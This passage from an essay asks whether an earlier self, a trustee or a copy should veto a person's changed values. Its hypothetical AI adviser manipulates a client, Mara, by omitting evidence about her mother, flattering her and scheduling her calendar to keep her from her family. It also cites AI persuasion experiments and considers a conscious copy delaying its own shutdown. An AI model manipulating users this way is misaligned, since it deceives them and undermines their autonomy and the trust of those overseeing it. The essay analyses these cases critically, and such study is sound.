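In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a goal precise. He defined the AI's goal by the judgement an imagined person would eventually reach, given a great deal of time and a very powerful computer. He claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

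In this design, the person who has finished deliberating makes the final decision, and they may be very different from the person who began. Ten copies of a mathematician who each work on a theorem for a week will probably keep much the same values, but a copy that thinks about morality for ten thousand years may not. More thinking can help someone solve a problem, but it can also change what they want, and a vague request to "think it over" allows both.

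One answer is to let the copy spend its first few years working out how to keep its values from drifting. This may be too optimistic, because the copy would have only what the simulation provides. A person thinking alone for years might also go mad, which suggests using a group of copies with good rules for working together. But somebody has to choose the members and the rules before the group can correct them. Most people would see the dangers of locking a few researchers in a house without internet for ten years and adopting their conclusions, but the same dangers are easy to overlook when the researchers are in a simulation.

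A carefully designed setting for reflection might still be safer than the ordinary world, which also changes people's values and may soon do so faster. Someone who thinks for less time may also act on a mistake they would otherwise have found. But Mara's copy is useful largely because it has not changed. It should get a narrow question and enough time to understand it, and it should answer before extended reflection changes its values.

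### Whether a hypothetical self has authority

Even a perfect copy of Mara would not have authority just because it resembled her. The problem is clearest with idealised selves. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or logical errors but turns altruists who read it into egoists. Someone who reads it will think it showed them the truth, while someone who refuses to read it may think it brainwashes people. To decide which of them is the idealised self, a person must already have a view about what counts as an improvement.

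The resulting self's approval is no help in judging a change in values, since even a person changed to care only about making paperclips might be glad of the change. The same person may also arrive at different values through different processes, perhaps by reading the same books in a different order.

One conclusion is that people can consult other versions of themselves as advisers but have to decide how much to defer to them. Someone who would hold a view under other conditions is not required to agree with it now. A man who learned that long reflection would make him cruel could reject that future self, even if he had once trusted such reflection.

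The same argument applies to an earlier self. If Mara's copy objects, the bank learns more about what she would have said on the day she signed, but not whether that objection binds her now. She gave the copy its authority when she signed, and she has since tried to withdraw that authority. The copy cannot settle the dispute by insisting that its appointment is valid. But the changed Mara might choose to talk to the copy, and she could take its objections seriously without having to obey them.

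### Briefing the veto holder

If the bank wakes a copy of Mara from the day she signed and tells it only that she no longer thinks family ties matter, the copy will almost certainly veto the change, because that was what she feared. The bank already knew this from her instruction, so it gains nothing by waking the copy.

Suppose instead that the copy reads every conversation Mara had with the adviser, all the books she read and everything she learned about her relatives. Having been through much of what changed her, it may come to agree with her. That could be because the reasons were good, or because the methods that worked on Mara also worked on a copy with the same weaknesses. This makes a copy a poor second opinion on whether Mara was manipulated, and consulting ten copies would not provide ten independent opinions because they would all share those weaknesses.

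Yudkowsky classifies extrapolated wishes by their distance from a person's present outlook. A wish is at short distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. A veto from the copy of Mara's earlier self is most informative at short distance, where a brief explanation is enough. At medium distance, the education may change the copy, and at long distance, a refusal may show only that the copy did not understand.

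The bank could brief the copy in stages and record its answer after each one. It might first describe the outcome, then the facts Mara learned, then her arguments, and finally the conversations. If the copy changes its mind after learning that Mara's parents had lied to her for years, an outsider can check whether they lied. If it changes its mind only after many hours of the adviser's conversation, the bank has more reason to worry about how the adviser talks.

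Several copies could receive the same material in different orders. If those that read the arguments first approve and those that read the facts first object, the verdict depends on the order. Agreement among them would be somewhat reassuring, although misleading material could affect them all in the same way.

Much therefore depends on who prepares the briefing. The company that runs the adviser has a conflict of interest. The changed Mara should be able to argue her case, but she should not choose everything the copy sees. An independent person could assemble the records, let someone argue the other side, and allow the copy to ask questions and read the originals.

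Yudkowsky suggests a way to check such rules for bias. He asks what advice he would give to people whose values he abhorred if they were building a powerful AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a disaster, and then follows that advice himself. Before signing, Mara could ask what briefing she would think fair for a woman with the opposite fear, that the year would make her too devoted to her family. If she would want that woman's earlier self to hear the arguments for devotion, her own earlier self should hear the arguments against it.

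### Approval one step at a time

The briefing problem is smaller if each version of Mara has to judge only the next one. Last month's Mara knows nearly everything this month's Mara knows, so she needs little explanation. But a series of small changes, each acceptable, may lead somewhere the first Mara would have rejected.

Suppose somebody preserves ten monthly versions of Mara and places their views about family on a line, with version 1 at position 1, version 2 at position 2, and so on. Each version accepts any other within 2 positions of its own. Every version therefore accepts the next, but version 1 rejects versions 4 through 10.

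| Version that must approve each month's change | What the rule limits | Where the change stops |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | The total distance from the start | At version 3 |
| The version from one month before | The size of a monthly change | It does not stop |
| The version from three months before, or version 1 until then | The speed of change | At version 3 |

The last rule stops Mara only because her values move too fast. If they moved half as fast, they would shift by 1.5 in three months, and she would pass every check. After nine months they would have shifted by 4.5, which version 1 would still reject. A delayed check therefore gives other people time to notice a change, but it does not hold Mara to her starting point.

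These rules correspond to the two relations that Parfit distinguished, continuity and connectedness. If each version only has to approve the next, an overlapping chain is enough, as it is for continuity. A veto by the first version depends on connectedness, or how closely the latest version is directly linked to the first.

Step-by-step approval is easy to abuse. If the adviser wants Mara to stop caring about her family and knows the rule, it can divide the change into steps small enough for each version of her to accept. Early steps matter most because they can alter the balance between her conflicting desires, and later versions of her will judge by the new balance.

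One proposal for AI systems that protect people while they deliberate would track small losses by assessing, at each step, how much of what the person valued was lost when the next version replaced them. It would then multiply together the shares that remained. If each of nine steps lost 5%, the result would be 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63, a total loss of about 37%. If any version judged a step to be a complete loss, the result would be zero however well things went afterwards, so every version would in effect have a veto.

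This detects a slow decline that each version notices and regrets a little, but not a change that each one welcomes. If all nine steps seem like improvements to the versions who judge them, nobody records a loss, and the product stays at 1 even though the first version would reject the tenth.

A veto at every step may also prevent a change that the first version would have welcomed. Someone leaving a strict religious group may go through months of loneliness and confusion before reaching a life they would always have liked. If a version just before the worst months can refuse to go on, the person may never reach that life. The first version could approve of the change after seeing the later life and learning what it took to reach it.

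A combination of the rules might suit Mara. Ordinary changes could go ahead if a recent version approves, while an objection from the first version could briefly freeze the savings and require an independent review. Since the first version is the most likely to misunderstand what has happened, it should not be able to order changes to her mind.

### When the veto should end

Yudkowsky thought that somebody must eventually make the last decision, after which the programmers would have no special role. A preserved earlier self needs a similar limit. A copy of Mara made at thirty and woken when she is seventy would have forty years to catch up on. The bank could leave it ignorant of most of her life or educate it until it no longer usefully represented her at thirty.

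The veto could expire after a fixed number of years, after a fixed number of uses, or once a review had upheld Mara's new view. A limit on uses matters for the reason Yudkowsky gave about repeated refusals. It would also stop the company from waking fresh copies and changing the briefing until one gave the answer the company wanted.

When the veto ends, the copy could remain available as an adviser. A record can simply be stored. A model needs an additional safeguard, because a company may update the language model it is built on. An update could change the model's predictions without changing its name, so the changed Mara might have to answer objections that her earlier self would never have raised.

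### If the copy is a person

A copy detailed enough to reason as Mara did might also be conscious. Yudkowsky discussed this problem in relation to extrapolation, and noted that people can imagine one another without creating new people. A system might likewise predict someone's choices without simulating them in full. But he accepted that avoiding conscious simulations could limit how accurately the system predicted individuals and introduce systematic errors, including errors about which simulations are conscious.

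If Mara's copy is a person, the bank cannot treat it as a document. Waking it, confronting it with its worst fear and then switching it off might wrong it badly. It would need at least decent surroundings, honest information about its situation, company if it stays awake for long, and a say in what happens to it afterwards. Pausing it between reviews would keep its values fixed, but more of the world it knew would be gone each time it woke. If it kept living between reviews, new experiences might change its values too.

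The copy would remember agreeing to all this, because it would have Mara's memories up to the day she signed. But it might change its mind on waking, just as Mara changed hers during the year. Anyone who thinks a competent person may always withdraw would have to let the copy refuse to judge her. If its makers forced it to judge her because it remembers signing, they would be enforcing one Ulysses contract against the copy to enforce another against Mara.

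A conscious copy might also have a personal stake in the decision, while Ruth has no comparable one. The copy could come to see the changed Mara as someone who had taken over its life, and reversion as the nearest thing to getting that life back. If it expected its makers to switch it off after the verdict, it would have a reason to delay.

If the copy were a person, others would have to respect its interests, but it would have no stronger claim to control Mara. The copy and the changed Mara would be two people alive at the same time, whose experiences have differed since the signing. A veto would therefore give the copy power over another person's mind, even though both remember making the same promise.

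## Telling corruption from a change of mind

Whoever can trigger the reversion, whether Ruth, a court or a copy of Mara, has to judge whether somebody should undo Mara's change of values. Pelc's question of how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust is an easier case of the same problem. Homer's crew knows from Circe's warning that the song has changed him, and the wax in their ears keeps it from affecting their own judgment.

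The wax would also have kept the crew from hearing Ulysses if he had shouted a warning about a rock ahead. Similarly, a trigger holder who won't listen to the changed person can't be misled by that person's bad arguments, but will also miss any good ones.

Pelc adapted his essay from a lecture about governments as well as individuals. One of the lecture's questions was when self-imposed constraints make people freer and when they become a form of domination, according to the University of Oxford's event notice, *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture* (2025). Pelc's examples include governments that print money before an election. An outsider can find the timing suspicious without knowing much economics. Ulysses's crew has a similar clue, since he demands release as the ship nears the Sirens.

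Mara changed over a year, and she has no reliable account of what the adviser does to people, as Ulysses had from Circe about the Sirens. Suppose the year could have gone in two ways. In one, the adviser argued that people owe each other something for kindness and shared history, and that being related adds nothing to what they owe. Mara can restate this argument, give the best objections to it and answer them. In the other, the adviser praised her independence whenever she complained about her relatives. It often brought up her mother's unkind remarks, but never the months her mother had spent nursing her through an illness. In both cases, Mara reaches the same conclusion, would pass an assessment of capacity, and asks for the savings in the same words.

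### What behaviour leaves open

Ruth might hope to tell the two apart by watching what Mara does. A standard model of choice shows why this may fail. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, many AI systems that learn people's preferences assume that the probability of a choice *c* is

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(β × *EU*(*c*))

where *EU*(*c*) is how much the person expects to value the result and β is how reliably they choose what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β rises they make fewer mistakes.

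Suppose Mara can give money to her relatives or to strangers. If she values giving to strangers 1 unit more than giving to her relatives, and her β is 2, she gives to strangers about 88% of the time. Now suppose she still values giving to her relatives 1 unit more, but something makes her tend to act against her values, so her β is −2. The difference in value and β have both changed sign, so their product is the same and she again gives to strangers about 88% of the time. We cannot tell from her choices alone whether her values have changed or she is acting against her old ones.

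Researchers usually rule out the second possibility by assuming that β is positive. That is sensible for most people on most days, but the dispute about Mara is over whether she is still acting on her own values. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a more general formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann, that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and how rational they are from observation without making some normative assumptions.

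The trigger holder therefore needs a further standard. There are four main candidates.

| Test | Question | Persuaded Mara | Flattered Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Are her new values bad? | Revert if they are | Revert if they are |
| Process | Did deception, pressure, isolation or exhaustion produce them? | Leave alone | Revert |
| Meta-preference | Did her earlier self name this kind of change as unwelcome? | Revert | Revert |
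| Counterfactual | Would she have changed without the AI system? | Revert if she would never have met the argument | Leave alone if she would have changed anyway |

### Whether the new values are bad

If Ruth judges the two Maras by the content of their values, she will treat them alike, because they hold the same values. If she thinks indifference to family is a serious moral failing, she will undo both changes, including the conclusion that the persuaded Mara reached honestly. If she thinks it is acceptable, she will undo neither, and the flattered Mara will keep a view that the adviser produced by hiding half the evidence.

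A change produced by manipulation can also pass the test. If the adviser had used the same flattery to make Mara give her savings to a children's hospital, most people would think well of her new generosity, but she would have the same complaint about how she acquired it.

Rational choice theory cannot supply the missing standard either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that expected utility theory concerns how to pursue one's preferences consistently and does not cover which preferences are acceptable. Ruth would have to rely on her own moral views, or on those of whoever wrote her mandate.

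The content of the new values matters more if they are dangerous. If Mara came to want to hurt her relatives, other people would be justified in stopping her. But they would be equally justified in stopping someone who had always wanted to hurt her relatives, so their reason would be to protect the relatives, not to restore Mara's earlier values.

### How the change came about

Looking at the process separates the two Maras, which is its great attraction. Franklin and colleagues distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation, and they report several ways of drawing the line. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The philosopher Ben Colburn holds that hidden influences are wrong because they leave people with preferences whose origin they cannot correctly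 understand. His account rules out manipulation and induced addiction but permits learning and deliberate work on one's own character.

Sunstein's standard may be too lenient for the flattered Mara. The praise may have bypassed her judgement, but the selective evidence did not. She thought hard about her mother's remarks and drew a reasonable conclusion from the evidence she had. Colburn's standard handles her case better, because she believes she has learned what her mother is like when she has learned only what the adviser chose to mention.

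But few people could meet Colburn's standard for everything they value. Children absorb loyalty to their family long before they can examine it, so the attachment that Mara's instruction protects might also fail to meet that standard. A trigger holder who checks only the new values for hidden causes will favour the old ones without comparing the two.

Some influences don't show up in the conversation. Franklin and colleagues stress that preferences and behaviour affect each other, and that a new habit often comes before the new preference. They also describe "sludge", which includes making an action needlessly slow or complicated. If the adviser manages Mara's calendar, it could schedule her work so that every visit home needs a day off and two changes of train. She would visit less and might then come to care less, even though the adviser had never lied to her or flattered her. To detect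 this, Ruth would have to read the calendar as well as the transcripts.

The process test can also err in the other direction, by rejecting a view that began badly but was later examined well. Suppose the flattered Mara finds out what the adviser left out, spends several months away from the adviser, talks to her mother, and still thinks family ties don't matter, for reasons she can now defend. The adviser still acted badly, but reversing her view would now mean undoing her own work. The usual warning signs, such as exhaustion, don't always mean that someone is wrong, either. A woman who has spent a sleepless week caring for her father may be right to conclude that her brothers will never help.

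### Experiments on AI persuasion

The most recent large experiments suggest another weakness in looking for lies and pressure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation about it. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI system about something unrelated.

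Ordinary members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 percentage points. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, researched the issues in advance and shifted opinions by 8.3 points. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

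The AI systems lost this advantage when the researchers made them write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Before that, their replies averaged 294 words, against the debaters' 54. The limits cut their checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and they did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate ones accounted for 75%.

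People were poor at noticing when a partner's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's sense that they had learned a lot.

These findings weaken two kinds of evidence that a trigger holder might rely on. Ruth can learn very little from the flattered Mara's sincere report that the year taught her a great deal about her family. The persuaded Mara can restate her argument, but Ruth must also check the facts it depends on. An adviser that never deliberately lied might still have given Mara more claims than she could examine. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the speed and length of the AI's messages may have left people less chance to think of objections. They also note evidence against this, since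 opinions formed with little scrutiny usually fade faster, and the AI's effect lasted proportionally at least as well as the human one.

Both effects had faded a good deal when the researchers surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

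A waiting period might therefore remove much of the effect of a single persuasive conversation. Mara's case is different because she talked to the adviser for a year and let it run part of her life. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers, so the results do not show what hundreds of conversations with a familiar adviser would do. Hackenburg and colleagues say the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

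### What the earlier self objected to

A trigger holder could use Mara's own standard instead of choosing one for her. Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, which are about which preferences to have, from "preference-change preferences", which are about how preferences form. Mara's instruction contains only a meta-preference, that she should go on caring about family, so a trigger holder who follows it will revert her whether she was persuaded or flattered into changing.

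Mara could have written a better instruction, saying that she was willing to lose her attachment through argument but not through flattery or hidden omissions. The test would then have distinguished the two versions. Ruth would have had to investigate the process after all, but by a standard Mara had chosen. This also partly settles where to draw the line, since one person may object to flattery while another enjoys it and discounts it.

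Even a test based on this better instruction would miss the problem if the adviser had instead flattered Mara out of caring about her friends. The test can also protect values that were bad to begin with, as when a strict religious group has taught a member to list doubt, new friends and outside reading as signs of corruption.

The strength of each preference also matters. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Mara's fear was strong when she signed, but her signature doesn't show whether it was stronger than her wish to be open to whatever the year might teach her, and she had mostly welcomed the prospect of changing.

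Asking what Mara would prefer with full information, time to reflect and no pressure might get around the limits of the signed document, but Franklin and colleagues reply that the choice of these conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people think their true preferences appear in the more emotional parts of their lives, and would not trust a calm, fully informed version of themselves to say what they love.

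A person may also welcome a foreseen change in their desires but not want to act on the new ones. The Stanford Humanities Center's *preferences among preferences* adds to the usual reading of the Sirens story that Ulysses wants his preference to change. He wants to feel the desire to give in to the song without acting on it, and the ropes make this possible. Mara might have felt similarly about the year. If she was curious how the world looks to someone without family feeling and afraid of what she would do in that state, her instruction supports keeping the savings in trust but doesn't support changing her mind back.

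### What would have happened without the AI system

Another way to avoid judging Mara's values is to compare her with the woman she would have become without the adviser. The natural shifts objective in the model by Carroll and colleagues is based on this comparison. It treats any effect an AI system has on a person as something to undo.

The test is harsh in the case where Mara is persuaded. She might never have encountered the argument about kindness and shared history without the adviser, so by this test her new view is the adviser's doing.

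The test may be too lenient in the flattered Mara's case. Suppose that, even without the adviser, she would have quarrelled with her mother that spring and lost her attachment to her family. By the test, the adviser then made no difference. But after a real quarrel, Mara would know what she was angry about and could make peace if her mother apologised. The flattered Mara has a false picture of her mother and no real quarrel that an apology could settle.

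"Without the adviser" must also specify what she would have had instead. She might have talked to a human counsellor, used another company's system, or spent the year listening to an aunt who used flattery to turn her in favour of the family. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that whether AI persuasion leaves citizens better informed depends on what it displaces, and that much existing political advocacy is itself selective or misleading.

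Experiments can measure such differences only for groups, and Mara is one person with no comparison group. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human persuader, depending on the kind of persuader. But nobody can tell which of the 48% would also have changed their minds after talking to a human.

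A deeper objection is that the comparison may stop making sense once AI systems shape a whole society. If Mara's mother, her friends and the writers she reads all have AI advisers, removing only Mara's still leaves her surrounded by people whose views AI systems have helped to form. Removing everyone's would mean imagining a society with different jobs, schools and politics, and there may be no fact about what Mara would have valued in it. The systems also change what people want while adapting to it. This situation is no longer remote, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

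A narrower comparison can avoid this objection. Ruth could ask whether Mara would have changed if the same adviser had mentioned her mother's months of nursing as often as her mother's unkind remarks. Ruth wouldn't have to imagine a world without AI, and she could get some evidence by showing Mara what was missing. She could also test whether other systems steer in the same direction when given the same conversations. But comparing systems cannot reveal a bias that all the available ones share, such as a slight tendency to discourage family loyalty.

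### Opinions and values

The persuasion experiments measured opinions about policies and a decision about small sums of money, not whether anyone's values had changed. Someone persuaded by an AI system to support a new health policy may always have wanted shorter hospital waits and now believe the policy would bring them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots changed people's moral stance. That is closer to a change in values, but a moral stance can also shift because of a new belief about the facts.

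The right remedy depends on whether a person's beliefs or values have changed. If Mara wants to keep her savings from her relatives because she believes they have been stealing from her, she may value family as much as ever. In that case her contract's trigger has not been met, though it might seem to have been, and if the belief is false, the remedy is to correct it. If she thinks family would not matter even if her relatives were kind and honest, her values have changed.

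Ruth could therefore correct every false or one-sided claim she can find and see whether Mara's attachment comes back. If it does, somebody had misled Mara about her relatives, and nobody needs to revert anything. This is the gentlest check available because it only gives Mara more information.

If Mara is still indifferent after learning the truth, Ruth can't rule out that deception caused the change. Mara may have stopped visiting her mother because she believed something false, then got out of the habit of thinking about her, and finally stopped caring. Franklin and colleagues describe how behaviour can change preferences in this way. Correcting the false belief a year later may not undo the changes that followed, so a change of values can outlast the deception that caused it.

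The line is not always clear, either. Many people could not say whether they value their families for their own sake or for the comfort and help they provide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so an inquiry should not stop at the preferences. Ruth would learn more by asking Mara what she thinks a daughter owes a mother, and why, than by asking whether family matters to her.

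### Why the adviser should not judge alone

The adviser has the fullest record of how Mara changed, but it has a conflict of interest in judging that change, and it would be relying on evidence it helped create. It arranged the calendar that kept her away from her family, so if it infers her values from her recent choices, it will conclude that she is indifferent to family. Even if that conclusion is accurate, it doesn't justify how she became indifferent.

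As trustee, Ruth can ask the adviser to explain itself, but it can produce dozens of claims in a few minutes, and she is unlikely to sense which are false. The same problem appeared in the persuasion experiments. This is another reason for her to work from the original records at her own pace. If she uses another company's system to help, she should limit the length of its answers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a different standard for the adviser's own behaviour. They think it is unclear what it means for an AI system to match a person's preferences once they have changed. They would instead have a general assistant meet the ideal of a good assistant, under norms that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. This avoids having to decide which Mara the adviser serves. Whatever she thought about family, she could have agreed beforehand that a good adviser doesn't hide evidence about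 someone's mother.

With such a standard, misconduct would be easier to recognise than corrupted values. Ruth could find that the adviser had broken the standard without deciding whether family ties matter. The standard would help less if the adviser had behaved well and Mara had changed anyway. People may also disagree about what a good assistant owes a client who has signed an instruction like hers. Some would expect the assistant to remind her of the instruction every month, while others would call that nagging her about values she no longer holds.

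The adviser's own account can still be useful, though its admissions deserve more weight than its denials. Ruth has good reason to begin a review if the adviser reports that it praised Mara whenever she criticised her relatives, but Ruth still has to read the transcripts if it reports that it treated both sides fairly.

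## What approval before and after the event can show

If Ruth is still unsure whether to override Mara's refusal after reading the transcripts, she might look for support in what Mara says at other times. Mara approved of the reversion when she signed, and she might thank Ruth for it afterwards. Defenders of the earlier self rely on advance approval, while defenders of forced treatment often appeal to the patient's later gratitude. On the view that the present self may always refuse, neither kind of approval can replace the agreement Mara is withholding now.

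Advance approval can work as permission, as when a patient consents to surgery before the anaesthetic. Thanks given afterwards come too late for that and are at most evidence that the refusal deserved less weight than it seemed to at the time. Researchers have asked psychiatric patients about both, and the answers are more favourable to self-binding than its critics might expect.

### What people with bipolar disorder want in advance

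*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) uses an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK had sent to its mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77% thought it was definitely or probably a good idea for people to have their advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness", 13% were neutral and 10% were against the idea.

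The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of these people gave. In this smaller group, 82% endorsed self-binding. The figure is higher partly because neutral respondents were much less likely to give reasons. Of those who endorsed self-binding, 89% mentioned that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Many described a clear shift between states, and some said they became a different person. Far fewer (13%) mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment or reducing risk.

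Among those who rejected self-binding, 40% said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. One respondent described being happy and productive when manic, and making progress in life that would be impossible in a hospital. About half of this group raised practical problems, such as a directive going out of date. Past detention was more common among those who endorsed self-binding (36%) than among those who rejected it (25%).

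The survey went to 20,134 people, and only 5.6% completed it or a parallel version for carers. Most of those who gave reasons were white British women, and many had degrees. People who feel strongly about advance planning were probably more likely to take part. The question began with the statement that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. It was also hypothetical, whereas Srebnik and Kim's participants had written real directives and were more divided about making them irrevocable.

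Someone in a severe episode is also unlikely to finish a long questionnaire, so the survey mostly records what people want when they are well enough to answer. Their answers still deserve considerable weight, because many of them had been through both states, often several times. But they were endorsing the power to overrule a self whose reasoning they distrust. Gergel and colleagues conclude that most respondents assumed a directive would apply only once they had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. The survey does not show that they would want to bind a later self who reasons as well as Mara does.

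### The thank-you theory

In the 1970s many American states allowed doctors to detain patients for being dangerous. The psychiatrist Alan Stone doubted that doctors could predict dangerousness well, and in his 1975 book *Mental Health and Law* he proposed a different standard, which he called the thank-you theory. Peele (1976), in a review also titled *Mental Health and Law*, explains that a commitment is acceptable on this theory if the patient, once rational again, would say, "Thank you for incarcerating and treating me against my will." Stone set conditions, including an assurance that the treatment would be effective.

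*Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999) tested whether patients change their minds. Researchers interviewed 433 people within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and interviewed about 270 of them again some weeks after discharge. Of the 64 who had first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 later said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had first said they needed it changed their minds.

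A better mood alone did not seem to explain why these patients changed their minds. It should also have made them remember their admission more fondly, but they described as much coercion as before and their feelings about it had not improved. Patients who felt coerced at admission were also less likely to change their minds about having needed it. The researchers therefore thought the name "thank you" was somewhat misleading, because many people came to believe they had needed treatment but were not grateful to those who forced it on them.

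Dax Cowart's case shows how much those judgements can differ. Doctors in Texas treated his severe burns for months in the 1970s while he asked them to stop. He survived, became a lawyer and said he was happy to be alive, but he always maintained that the doctors should have respected his refusal. If a researcher had asked only whether he was glad to have survived, his answer would have looked much like approval of the treatment.

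Approval rates vary across larger studies. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that 62.6% of 1,353 patients in ten European countries approved of their admission three months later. Approval was 57.7% among patients whom staff had medicated by force and 64.6% among the rest. In a comparison of sites in eleven countries, the share of patients who thought after three months that their admission was right ranged from 46% at a Swedish site to 86% at an Italian one, and differences in diagnosis and symptoms did not explain the gap. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized* (2022) cites an English study in which only 40% of patients thought a year later that their detention had been justified. Only about half of the patients first interviewed in that study took part again.

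People who still object have reasons that can remain after they recover. Christina Katsakou and her colleagues found that patients who thought their detention was wrong believed less coercive help would have been enough, and saw the detention as an unjust loss of autonomy and a lasting threat to their independence. Others agreed they had needed urgent treatment but thought a short voluntary stay might have worked.

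Most of these studies did not test whether patients had regained the capacity to decide, which matters if their approval is to count as a recovered person's judgement. Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London tested this in 94 patients who had lacked capacity on admission, following them up after about a month or at discharge. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 (83%) said that doctors had made the right decisions for them, compared with 20 (41%) of the 49 who had not regained it but could answer the question.

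The Maudsley result is good evidence for Stone's theory, though the groups were small and some patients may have hoped that agreeing with their doctors would get them home sooner. It also shows that people's answers depend on the state they are in when asked. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026) similarly reports that many patients later accepted that hospital care, including compulsory care, had been necessary, even though they still viewed the experience negatively. It cites earlier research linking patients' acceptance of treatment to how far they have recovered.

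### How each set of values approves of itself

Psychiatry has an independent reason to listen to the recovered patient, because an assessor can test the patient's capacity without asking whether the patient approves of what the doctors did. *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* quotes the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who thinks later approval does not cancel the earlier refusal but can show that doctors may have been right not to value it too highly.

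Mara can weigh the decision equally well before and after her change, so a test of capacity gives Ruth no reason to prefer either answer. Suppose Ruth considers having Mara's values changed back, and each version of Mara judges the result by the values she holds at the time.

| Who judges | The change stands | Somebody undoes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mara with her recorded values | Disapproves | Approves |
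| Mara with her present values | Approves | Disapproves |

Whether the change stands or somebody successfully restores Mara's old values, she will tell a researcher who visits next year that she approves of the outcome, because she will no longer hold the values that would make her disapprove. Stone's theory would then support whatever Ruth had done. It would equally support the adviser, since the flattered Mara is also pleased with how the year turned out.

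One can put the problem in terms of probability. When Ruth learns that Mara approves of the reversion, the odds that it was right change as follows:

odds after = odds before × *P*(approval | right) / *P*(approval | wrong)

Here *P*(approval | right) is the chance that Mara approves if the reversion was right, and *P*(approval | wrong) is the chance that she approves if it was wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that patients later approve of 80% of justified detentions and 20% of unjustified ones. A patient's approval then quadruples the odds that the detention was justified. If restoring Mara's values would make her approve 95% of the time whether or not it was right, her approval multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so it gives Ruth no evidence that the reversion was right. Approval from every past customer would not help either, since a method that reliably produced approval would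 also produce it in the wrong cases.

Psychiatry may have some of this circularity too. The survey respondent who valued mania might thank the doctors after treatment because they no longer valued it. But psychiatric treatment does not guarantee approval. In the American study, 61% of committed patients who had at first denied needing hospitalization still denied it after treatment. Because patients can recover and still think the doctors were wrong, a patient's later approval is some evidence that the treatment was justified.

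Mara's later answer can also be meaningful under milder forms of reversion. If the bank only keeps her savings in trust, her values stay as they are, and a researcher will later meet the same person the bank overruled. If Mara is still indifferent to family but says she is glad the bank waited, Ruth could not attribute this to restored values. Mara might have learned that she would have lost the money in a bad investment. A reset adviser is a less clear case, because it may have drawn Mara back towards her old values by the time anyone asks.

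### Asking with the device on and off

Doctors can rarely ask a person about the same decision in two different states, but a Dutch case that Leentjens and colleagues reported in 2004 came close. A 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease was receiving deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device stimulates the brain electrically. The treatment relieved his physical symptoms but made him manic, and medication did not control the mania.

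The doctors considered the patient unable to give informed consent while the device was on. He could decide when it was off, but he was then severely disabled. He had to choose between living in a nursing home with a clear mind and moving much more freely as a manic patient in a psychiatric hospital. The doctors asked him while the device was off, and he chose to have it on.

His answer is more informative than ordinary self-approval because it did not favour the state he was in when he gave it. While lucid, he chose a life in which doctors would no longer consider him competent. The equivalent in Mara's case would be her earlier self welcoming the loss of her attachment to family, or her present self asking for it back.

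His reasons are harder to establish. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* discusses Kraemer's suggestion that the patient may have felt more authentic when stimulated and found life without stimulation alienating. The paper calls this speculative, since the patient did not say it himself. He may have wanted only to be able to move, and accepted the mania as a side effect. In that case, his choice would not show that he approved of the values he had when manic.

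Suppose instead that he had always wanted the device left as it was, whether on or off. The doctors would have asked him with it off, because only then could he give informed consent, and they would have left it off. If they had asked with it on, he would have chosen to keep it on, so the timing of the question would have decided the outcome. The doctors could at least have defended their choice by citing his capacity, but nobody could defend a choice between the two Maras that way. The company might ask her after a long conversation with the adviser, Ruth might ask after a month at her mother's house, and either could then report that Mara had decided freely.

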